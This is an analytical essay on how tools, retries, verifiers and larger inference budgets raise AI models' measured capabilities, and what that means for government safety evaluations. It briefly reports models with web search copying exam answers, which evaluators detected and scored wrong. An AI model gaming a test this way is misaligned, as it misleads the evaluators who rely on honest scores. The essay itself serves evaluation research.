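Suppose a task has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance of finishing the whole task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Now add a checker that catches a share c of the errors and allows one retry. If r is the chance of getting a step right at the first attempt, the chance of getting it right in the end is

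r′ = r + (1 − r) · c · r.

With r = 0.95 and c = 0.80, the model fails a step 5% of the time, the checker catches 80% of those failures, and 95% of the retries succeed. This raises the success rate per step to r′ = 0.988, so the chance of completing all twenty steps is 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. The model's weights are unchanged, but this is more than double the original figure.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the checker never rejects correct work, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Retries are often less likely to succeed, because a model that misunderstood a step may misunderstand it again. If only half the retries succeed, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the whole task 54% of the time.

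A checker that sometimes rejects correct work also helps less. If it does so with probability f, and retries again succeed at rate r, the formula becomes

r′ = r · [1 + (1 − r)(c − f)].

At f = 0.10, the chance of finishing falls from 79% to 71%. If f is larger than c, the model would do better without the checker. How much a checker reports also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in their study of inference budgets.

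*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly in single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Each of the five got at least one answer right in every family of related questions. Their failures therefore look more like lapses, which a good checker can catch, than missing abilities.

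### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model in July 2026, gives scores in both conditions for several tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, written to be difficult for specialists and hard to answer with a quick web search. Chartography tests reading values from specialised charts. In BenchCAD, the model is shown pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that draws it. The score is the overlap in volume between the resulting shape and the correct one. GDP.pdf tests the reading of long professional documents.

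| Test | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, tools | Opus 5, no tools | Opus 5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| Chartography | 17.0% | 75.0% | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD | 27.7% | 52.1% | 36.6% | 82.1% |
| GDP.pdf | 77.5% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 85.5% |

The largest gains came from simple tools. For Chartography and BenchCAD, Anthropic provided an image-cropping tool and a container (a closed-off computing environment) holding the image files and standard software libraries. The model could enlarge part of a chart and measure it, or draw its version of a part and compare the drawing with the original. On both tests, Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with reasoning alone at the same cost or less, so the gain did not come from a larger budget. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers and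 that extra reasoning helped less with perception than with text.

Tools added almost nothing where the model could already do the work by reasoning alone. On ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. It also wrote correct proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools.

Tools can also change which of two models scores higher. On BenchCAD without tools, Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, scored 37.8% and Opus 5 scored 36.6%. With tools, Opus 5 led by 82.1% to 67.8%. On GDP.pdf, Opus 5 led by 1.6 points without tools and trailed by 1.8 with them, though differences that small may be chance. An evaluator who compared the two models on BenchCAD only without tools would have found them nearly equal and missed the 14-point gap.

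On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's tools included web search and code execution, so the gain of about 8 points combines the effects of both. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 gained more, rising from 42.7% without tools to 60.0% with them, according to the developer's own figures, cited in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores. DeepSeek did not specify the tools, so the two developers' gains are not strictly comparable. Scores for the same model also vary between sources. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 63.6% with tools, about a point below Anthropic's figure.

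Another difficulty is that a model with web search may find the test's answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if the model had copied them. The remaining error is probably small. After Anthropic (2026) improved its detection of cheating for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases, and that model's score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

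### What GPT-6 Astra built in PRO-LONG

A model with a code interpreter can also write its own tools. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own programs in a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from other systems. For each ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the game's state, search for good moves and plan ahead, and it kept notes in files. On the harder games, it wrote small software libraries.

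One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then one for the rules of combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. It also wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Fox and colleagues had seen similar behaviour from Claude Fable 5, which wrote a script that replayed every logged action through its model of the game and compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones.

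Little of this came from the scaffold. PRO-LONG's instructions are about 30 lines long and contain no method for solving games. Rodionov's rival scaffold had a prompt of about 600 lines that told the model to write and maintain a simulator. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1% to PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes another set-up, in which the program controlling a Codex agent contained no game-solving logic.

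*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* examines runs in which the sandbox had no network connection and the agent could not see files from other games, so it could learn a game's rules only by playing it. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

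### When tools and retrieved text lower performance

Fox and colleagues cite earlier research on *context rot*, the decline in a model's performance as its context grows, which occurs even in models whose windows hold a million tokens. Their experiments show that a good external memory can replace much of the window. Codex compacts its record when it reaches a set size. When the researchers lowered that limit from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the score of the agent with the log went from 41.2% to 44.3%, a difference within the range of chance. The agent without the log did steadily worse as the limit fell.

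Scores also fall when documents don't reach the model intact. Anthropic found that its test program for GDP.pdf had been cutting off documents longer than 100 pages, and scores rose significantly after it fixed the error. An evaluator who missed the same error would have attributed the lower scores to the model. Retrieved text can also be outdated or false, and a model that relies on it may abandon a correct answer from its training. Tools also take work to manage. Without a log, GPT-5.5 used 59% of its tool calls to navigate and write to its files, compared with 19% when it had one.

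Because tools can lower a score, an evaluator should run a model both with and without them and keep the better score as the lower bound.

### Tools that compute and tools that inform

A foreign evaluator can rebuild a tool that only computes. Interpreters, search algorithms and image croppers are public or easy to write, and a strong model can write many of them itself, as Astra did. The evaluator pays for engineers and inference. Fox and colleagues spent about $1,500 running Fable 5 on the 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, and it scored 94.6%.

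Even early tools improved AI models with little additional training. In the 2023 survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much more training computation would have been needed to match the gains from such tools. Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on some tests, although GPT-3 had taken more than 20 times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation. Giving WebGPT a web browser improved its results on one question-answering test by as much as increasing its training computation more than 13 times, and took about 0.01% of the original training computation. These figures exclude human labour and the resources needed to collect the material that a search engine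 searches.

If a tool supplies information from the host's classified data, unpublished experimental results or private laboratory, an evaluator without access to those sources cannot reproduce it. Suppose a host's model proposes new alloys, and an automated laboratory makes each one and returns its measured strength the next day. An evaluator with the same weights and scaffold could simulate the alloys, but its simulation would be based on published measurements. It could build its own laboratory, but it would start without the host's accumulated results and might not know which experiments to repeat.

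Some tools that look like pure computation also carry information. If a simulator's owner adjusted it to match secret tests, for example, it contains information from those tests. The record of a model's past work can be just as valuable. Fox and colleagues had agents play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, five times in a row from the same random seed, the number the game uses to generate its dungeon. In the first game, GPT-5.6 did only modestly better with PRO-LONG than without it. After five games, with the log carried over, its best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the agent without the log. A host may have months of such logs from its own projects, while an evaluator who receives only the weights has none.

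There is little public evidence about the private tools that states give their models. The measurements here come from companies and academic researchers, who mostly used public tools and data, so they are a poor guide to what secret data would add. Much of what a web search returns was probably already in the model's training data, so the 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam could understate the value of information that was never public. Secret data could also add nothing if it is irrelevant to the task.

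An evaluator can at least measure how well a model uses unfamiliar documents. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, a model receives a closed set of emails, templates and case files for each task and must produce a finished piece of legal work. Opus 5 met 94% of the grading criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 24% of tasks. States could write similar tests around invented intelligence reports or laboratory records. A high score would show that the model can use such material, but the evaluator would still have to guess what the host's own files contain.

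## How far does a larger inference budget raise performance?

An evaluator who cannot copy a host's secret files can still buy the same kind of computation, though rarely as much. Recent models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt on cyberattack exercises, while models of similar age stopped improving within 16,000 tokens on a set of difficult medical questions. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether a model can find out that an answer is wrong and then try something better.

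### One long attempt or many short ones

In *serial* spending, the model keeps working on a single attempt, reading the error from the last test and dropping ideas that failed. In *parallel* spending, the scaffold starts several runs from the same prompt, none of which can see the others' work, and chooses among the results. The calendar repair was serial because the second change depended on the failure of the first. It would have been parallel if ten copies of the model had each proposed one change.

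Serial work takes time because each step has to wait for the one before. In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, the OpenAI research scientist Noam Brown describes how quickly attempts have lengthened. OpenAI's o1 model worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and a later model for hours on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. Parallel runs finish sooner, but Brown considers them a less efficient use of computation. A host with many chips and little time might still choose parallel runs.

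### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, then 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 tries give 99%. An evaluator who allowed one try would almost certainly record a failure on a problem that the host could solve nearly every time with 500 tries. But the host would need a verifier to pick out the roughly five correct answers among the 500.

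The formula describes a single problem. In a set of N problems, each has its own probability pᵢ, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives the expected share solved as the average

(1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

The average usually rises more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. If every problem has a p of 1%, 100 tries solve 63% of them. If half the problems have a p of 2% and the model can never solve the rest, the average p is still 1%, but 100 tries solve only 43%, and no number of tries solves more than half. Real test sets often contain many problems with a very small p. The 2025 paper models this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, which makes the unsolved share shrink roughly in proportion to k^−α. If α is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many tries, whereas it takes only 69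 more tries if every problem has a p of 1%.

Tries are also less independent than they look, because they all start from the same weights and prompt. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Noam Brown's talk, warns that repeated samples may duplicate the same mistake. For a question the model keeps misreading, p is close to zero, and an evaluator cannot determine how close from a handful of failures.

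*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n tries per problem give an evaluator only n facts about how p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, varies across the set (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ), no matter how many problems the set contains. With one try each, the evaluator learns only the average p. An average of 1% could mean that every problem has a p of 1%, in which case 100 tries at each would solve about 63% of them. It could also mean that the model always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the others, in which case 100 tries would still solve 1%.

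*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments that ran models up to 10,000 times per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one try solved. On real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one try. On programming-contest problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 tries.

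Repeated tries can thus make up for some missing training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that it takes roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to replace each order of magnitude of training computation. Repeated tries can also be cheaper than a single try with another model. Five tries with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software repairs for $10.80 in total, while a single try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

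### Choosing among the answers

The software repairs came with tests that could reject a wrong answer. Where no such check exists, a common substitute is *majority voting*, in which the scaffold takes the most frequent answer among the tries. Brown and colleagues tested voting, and selection by a model trained to score answers, on mathematics problems. As the number of tries went from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems that at least one try solved) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

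Voting levels off because it finds the model's most common answer, which is usually clear after a modest number of tries. If 20% of tries give the right answer and 30% agree on the same wrong one, a vote among 10,000 will almost certainly choose the wrong one, while a vote among three would sometimes be right by luck. More votes can therefore lower a score, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) attributes to the mix of easy and hard questions in a set. Voting still helps at small budgets. According to Noam Brown, it raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but such gains stop before 100 tries.

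Imperfect verifiers impose a different limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes a verifier that rejects correct answers, which the host can overcome with more tries, from one that accepts wrong answers. Let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes, and suppose every correct answer passes. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

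If p and f are both 1%, this is about 50% for any k. More tries make it more likely that something passes, but not that what passes is right.

### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

Cyberattack exercises have unusually good verifiers, since an attack either reaches its target or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran a selection of their private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual, and AISI published the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones.

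Extra budget rarely made much difference to older models, which lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on them.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If S(b) is the success rate at budget b, and g is the gain per doubling, then over the range tested

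S(b) ≈ S(b₀) + g · log₂(b/b₀).

In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add an average of a little over 5 percentage points. If the trend continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion.

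The first gains from a larger inference budget are cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 to about $20, though a few hard tasks approached $100. A hundred tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000 per model at AISI's average, which a government could easily afford.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests testing near the lowest point. That budget suits an evaluator estimating what a cost-conscious criminal could do, but a state that badly needs one particular success may pay many times the minimum.

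AISI warns that the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The study also covered only cyber tasks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest scores may not keep rising this way on all software work.

### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

In their June 2026 paper, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond cyberattacks. The AISI team ran five benchmarks on three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also added existing AISI data from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models. One cyber benchmark is a set of 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last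 Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task in each of two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that the program had saved its answer. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on the medical test, how many points it had earned. In both, it could resubmit up to 999 times per attempt. The scaffold compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A second model stopped the attempt if at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

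The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget evaluators usually allow and the much larger cap in this study. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of software repairs, FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics, and HealthBench Hard of medical conversations graded against physician-written criteria. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

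| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
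| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The error ranges are almost as wide as the two largest gains. For FrontierMath, the range runs from less than 1 point to nearly 23. That result comes from only twelve tasks, and some of those public problems may have been in newer models' training data. The results support the claim that a typical budget can greatly understate performance on these two tests, but they are too imprecise to establish by how much.

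TerminalBench scores rose little with extra budget, but the cap was only 1.4 times the usual maximum. Per tenfold increase, the gain is closer to FrontierMath's, though with an error of about 7 points either way. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Software tasks need large budgets, and public tests of them already tend to allow a good deal. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one changed almost nothing.

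McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. This measures coverage, so it reflects usable performance only if someone can later pick out the right answer. When they scored only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

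### Whether the curve is still rising

A score at the cap means more if the evaluator also knows whether it was still going up. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full cap with the score at half of it:

growth at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.6% at 10 million grows by 2 points on this measure. For now, the researchers treat anything under 1 point as a plateau.

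By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

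A performance curve can flatten for reasons other than the model's weights. When the model received no feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because it kept submitting the same answer. These attempts had tokens left, so a higher cap alone would have changed little. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have improved the results, or might have produced more wrong answers. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens, which fits the continued rise in performance there.

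### Feedback and fresh starts

Letting a model submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling it whether each answer was right clearly raised scores further on two of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

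How much of this a host could obtain in practice depends on the task. Someone with a hard scientific question has no answer key, so the lower figure is the better guide for questions like those in the exam. A person writing software or breaking into a computer, however, gets feedback from the machine. McFadyen and colleagues therefore regard the feedback condition as most realistic for work that can be checked externally, such as by running code or verifying a formal proof.

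From the same records, they also estimated how one long attempt would compare with ten parallel attempts given a tenth of the tokens each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At each benchmark's cap, splitting the budget raised the average score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but by only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Questions on Humanity's Last Exam take little work per attempt, so splitting helped once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, it helped only above 23 million tokens, because an attempt fails if it is cut short before finding the fault.

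The HealthBench figure is doubtful. A small AI model graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2 on a scale of about 0 to 1. Taking the best of ten attempts keeps the errors that raise a score and discards those that lower it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that would be true of a plain average, not of a best-of-ten score. The exam result is much more reliable, since the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

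The advantage of fresh starts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. An evaluator who ran many short attempts would therefore most underestimate the models that can work longest.

### Newer models and longer tasks

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so. They examined six benchmarks, which did not include The Last Ones. Reach improved on all six, and on several the gains came mainly from harder tasks. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four.

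Small budgets can show efficiency gains well, but newer models also reach harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so a fixed small budget can hide more of what each generation adds. AISI shows this effect on time horizon, measured on cyber tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the strongest models, the estimate was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Over the past year, the trend between successive models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Two states could therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving just because they tested at different budgets.

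A cap on tokens lowers performance most on long tasks. In data on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes five to ten times the tokens. AISI's own rounded examples rise much faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Individual tasks also vary widely, so the law is a rough guide at best. Still, no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

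### A $100 test and a $10 million operation

Noam Brown argues from such results that current safety evaluations are "broken". He says evaluators usually spend less than $100 on inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. That is a 100,000-fold difference, or nearly 17 doublings. AISI's measurements cover four or five of them.

The repeated-attempts formula shows why the difference could matter. At AISI's average of $10 a run, $100 buys ten runs and $10 million buys a million. If a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of completing a certain attack in a single run, ten runs would almost certainly all fail, while a million independent runs would almost certainly include a success. The evaluator would correctly report that the model failed all ten runs, but that result would be no use for predicting what the host could do with a million.

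But the example favours the host, because it assumes that p is above zero, that the runs do not share a mistake, and that a verifier finds the successful run. A million attempts on a live network would also alert its owner, although a state might practise on a copy first.

The measured plateaus are the best evidence against a general claim that spending more on inference raises capability. More tokens barely raised HealthBench scores and raised SWE-Bench Pro scores only a little, and the larger budget that METR gave Claude Code barely helped it. AISI expects extra computation to help most where an agent can check its own work, and less where feedback is absent, slow or unreliable. For the host that designs alloys, each laboratory result takes a day, and $10 million of inference would not shorten that wait. However, all of these plateaus come from particular scaffolds and from budgets far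 below $10 million. They weaken Brown's argument for some kinds of task, but not for cyberattacks, where scores were still rising when the tests stopped.

A given sum will also buy more as prices fall. Brown expects a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. An expensive test now could then serve as a warning of what many people will be able to do later. A host would also get more each year from the same weights and the same spending.

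In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes plotting performance against computation instead of reporting one number, and rewriting companies' safety frameworks around realistic high budgets. Similarly, AISI has begun testing models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation no longer enables a model to complete new tasks.

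Evaluators often cannot run enough inference to measure such curves. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share one access point with other testers and soon hit its usage caps. More money does not solve the problem for long serial runs. Brown points out that if a host leaves a system working for a month, the only sure way to learn what it can do by the end is to run it for a month.

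## Do the weights set a ceiling that inference cannot pass?

The evidence supports the claim that weights limit what a system can do with a given amount of computation and a given way of checking its answers, and the host strongly influences both. It does not support the stronger claim that weights fix a level no amount of inference could pass. If they did, an evaluator would not need to run a system for a month to learn the most it could do.

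### The case for a ceiling

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla makes the fullest recent case for such a ceiling in an August 2026 analysis. He wrote it on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He gathered published results for many models on four tests: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), the AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped the runs by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. These averages rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off.

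When he grouped the models by the half-year of their release, the curve again flattened for every group. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before the gains stopped. When he grouped the models by training computation, those trained with more computation scored higher at every token budget.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times as much computation to train. It scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suspects that the difficulty of the test explains the difference. If so, extra inference widens the gap between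 weak and strong models on hard problems, the ones an evaluator would worry about most.

Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, compared a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family with a model about 14 times larger, and let the small one use all the computation saved by its size for inference. If the developer expected few queries, the small model had a large budget for each and often did better. If the developer expected many, it still did better on easy questions but did worse on hard ones. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which extra samples help more than extra training only if the task is easy enough and the program that scores the answers is good. However, a state that needs a handful of successful operations has few queries to run, which is the case where Snell's small model did best.

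Some tasks seem to have been out of reach until models were trained further. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) let models do tasks that they could not do before "with any amount of test-time compute", including many of METR's. Nobody has tried every amount, so this is a judgement based on limited budgets. It is consistent, though, with AISI's cyber tests, in which older models gained little from a larger budget.

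### Trading training for inference

To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. From these figures, Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. But the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

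Even the corrected figure is rough, because each of his training groups spans half an order of magnitude. The models in these two groups could differ in training by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would put the exchange rate between 0.8 and 2.3. Models with less training also tend to be smaller and to need less computation per token, so 14 times the tokens is probably less than 14 times the computation.

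He compares his result with an older estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), whose *Trading off compute in training and inference* studied five techniques that let a developer use more compute for one and less for the other. They expected that in most language tasks, one or two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could save about one order of magnitude of training compute. Where a machine can check answers easily and failures do little harm, as in programming against automatic tests, they thought five or six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute might replace three or four of training compute.

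If we plot training computation against inference computation and join the combinations that give the same performance, the line is roughly L-shaped. A developer can exchange one kind of computation for the other near the bend, but along the arms, adding more of one no longer saves any of the other. A ceiling on inference is the arm where even a huge inference budget cannot make up for any further cut in training. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the range over which the exchange works is often a few orders of magnitude.

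Training can also reach a ceiling without enough inference. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. Once the programs played almost perfectly, making the network larger was not enough to improve them further, and they needed more search.

Villalobos and Atkinson also examined results from AlphaCode, an early programming model. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its candidate programs for grading, performance levelled off as it produced more candidates. Extra inference stopped being a useful substitute for training once about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute had replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. When AlphaCode could submit every candidate, producing more still improved performance after an increase of six orders of magnitude. The weights were the same in both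 cases, so the first plateau came from the difficulty of choosing ten good programs. They had little confidence in the size of the second effect, because they had extended their fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, performance eventually levelled off even without a limit on submissions.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues calculated compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

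1. Find the performance p of a model trained with computation C.
2. Find its performance p* after adding the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one of their examples, a second model rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the one it rates highest. Without this second model, the first would have needed more than 26 times the training computation to do as well. Training the second model took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but each answer took about 200 times as much inference.

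Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 summarized these gains as equivalent to about five times the training computation, and said they usually required a one-time use of less than 1% of the computation in the original training.

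The size of the gain depends on the test. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of following instructions as much as increasing its training computation by a factor of more than 3,900, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. A gain of 26 on mathematics problems does not make a model equal to one trained with 26 times the computation, which would probably be better at many other things too. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

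If we know how much extra inference a technique uses, we can also use its gain to calculate an exchange rate between inference and training. The rater uses 200 times the inference (2.3 orders of magnitude) for a gain equivalent to 26 times the training (1.4 orders of magnitude), so about 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training. The table compares this rate with other estimates, including a mathematics example from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which warns that developers could stay below legal limits on training by moving computation to inference. Davidson and colleagues' gains are minimums, so the rates based on them are maximums.

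| Technique | Source | Extra inference (orders) | Training replaced (orders) | Inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex, far from perfect play | Villalobos and Atkinson | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Programming, ten submissions | Villalobos and Atkinson | 1.45 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Programming, unlimited submissions | Villalobos and Atkinson | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Davidson and colleagues | 1 | over 0.95 | under 1.1 |
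| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Davidson and colleagues | 2.3 | over 1.4 | under 1.7 |
| An agent scaffold for programming | Davidson and colleagues | 1.9 | over 1 | under 2.0 |
| More samples, mathematics | *Defending Compute Thresholds* | 1 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| More tokens, GPQA Diamond | Ruiloba Portilla | 1.2 | about 1 | 1.2 |

The rates are fairly similar, but the sources are not fully independent. Villalobos worked on the first two studies, and *Defending Compute Thresholds* draws on his work. The rows also differ in how far the exchange extends, from less than one order of magnitude of training compute to three. That range matters more than the rate for deciding whether there is a ceiling.

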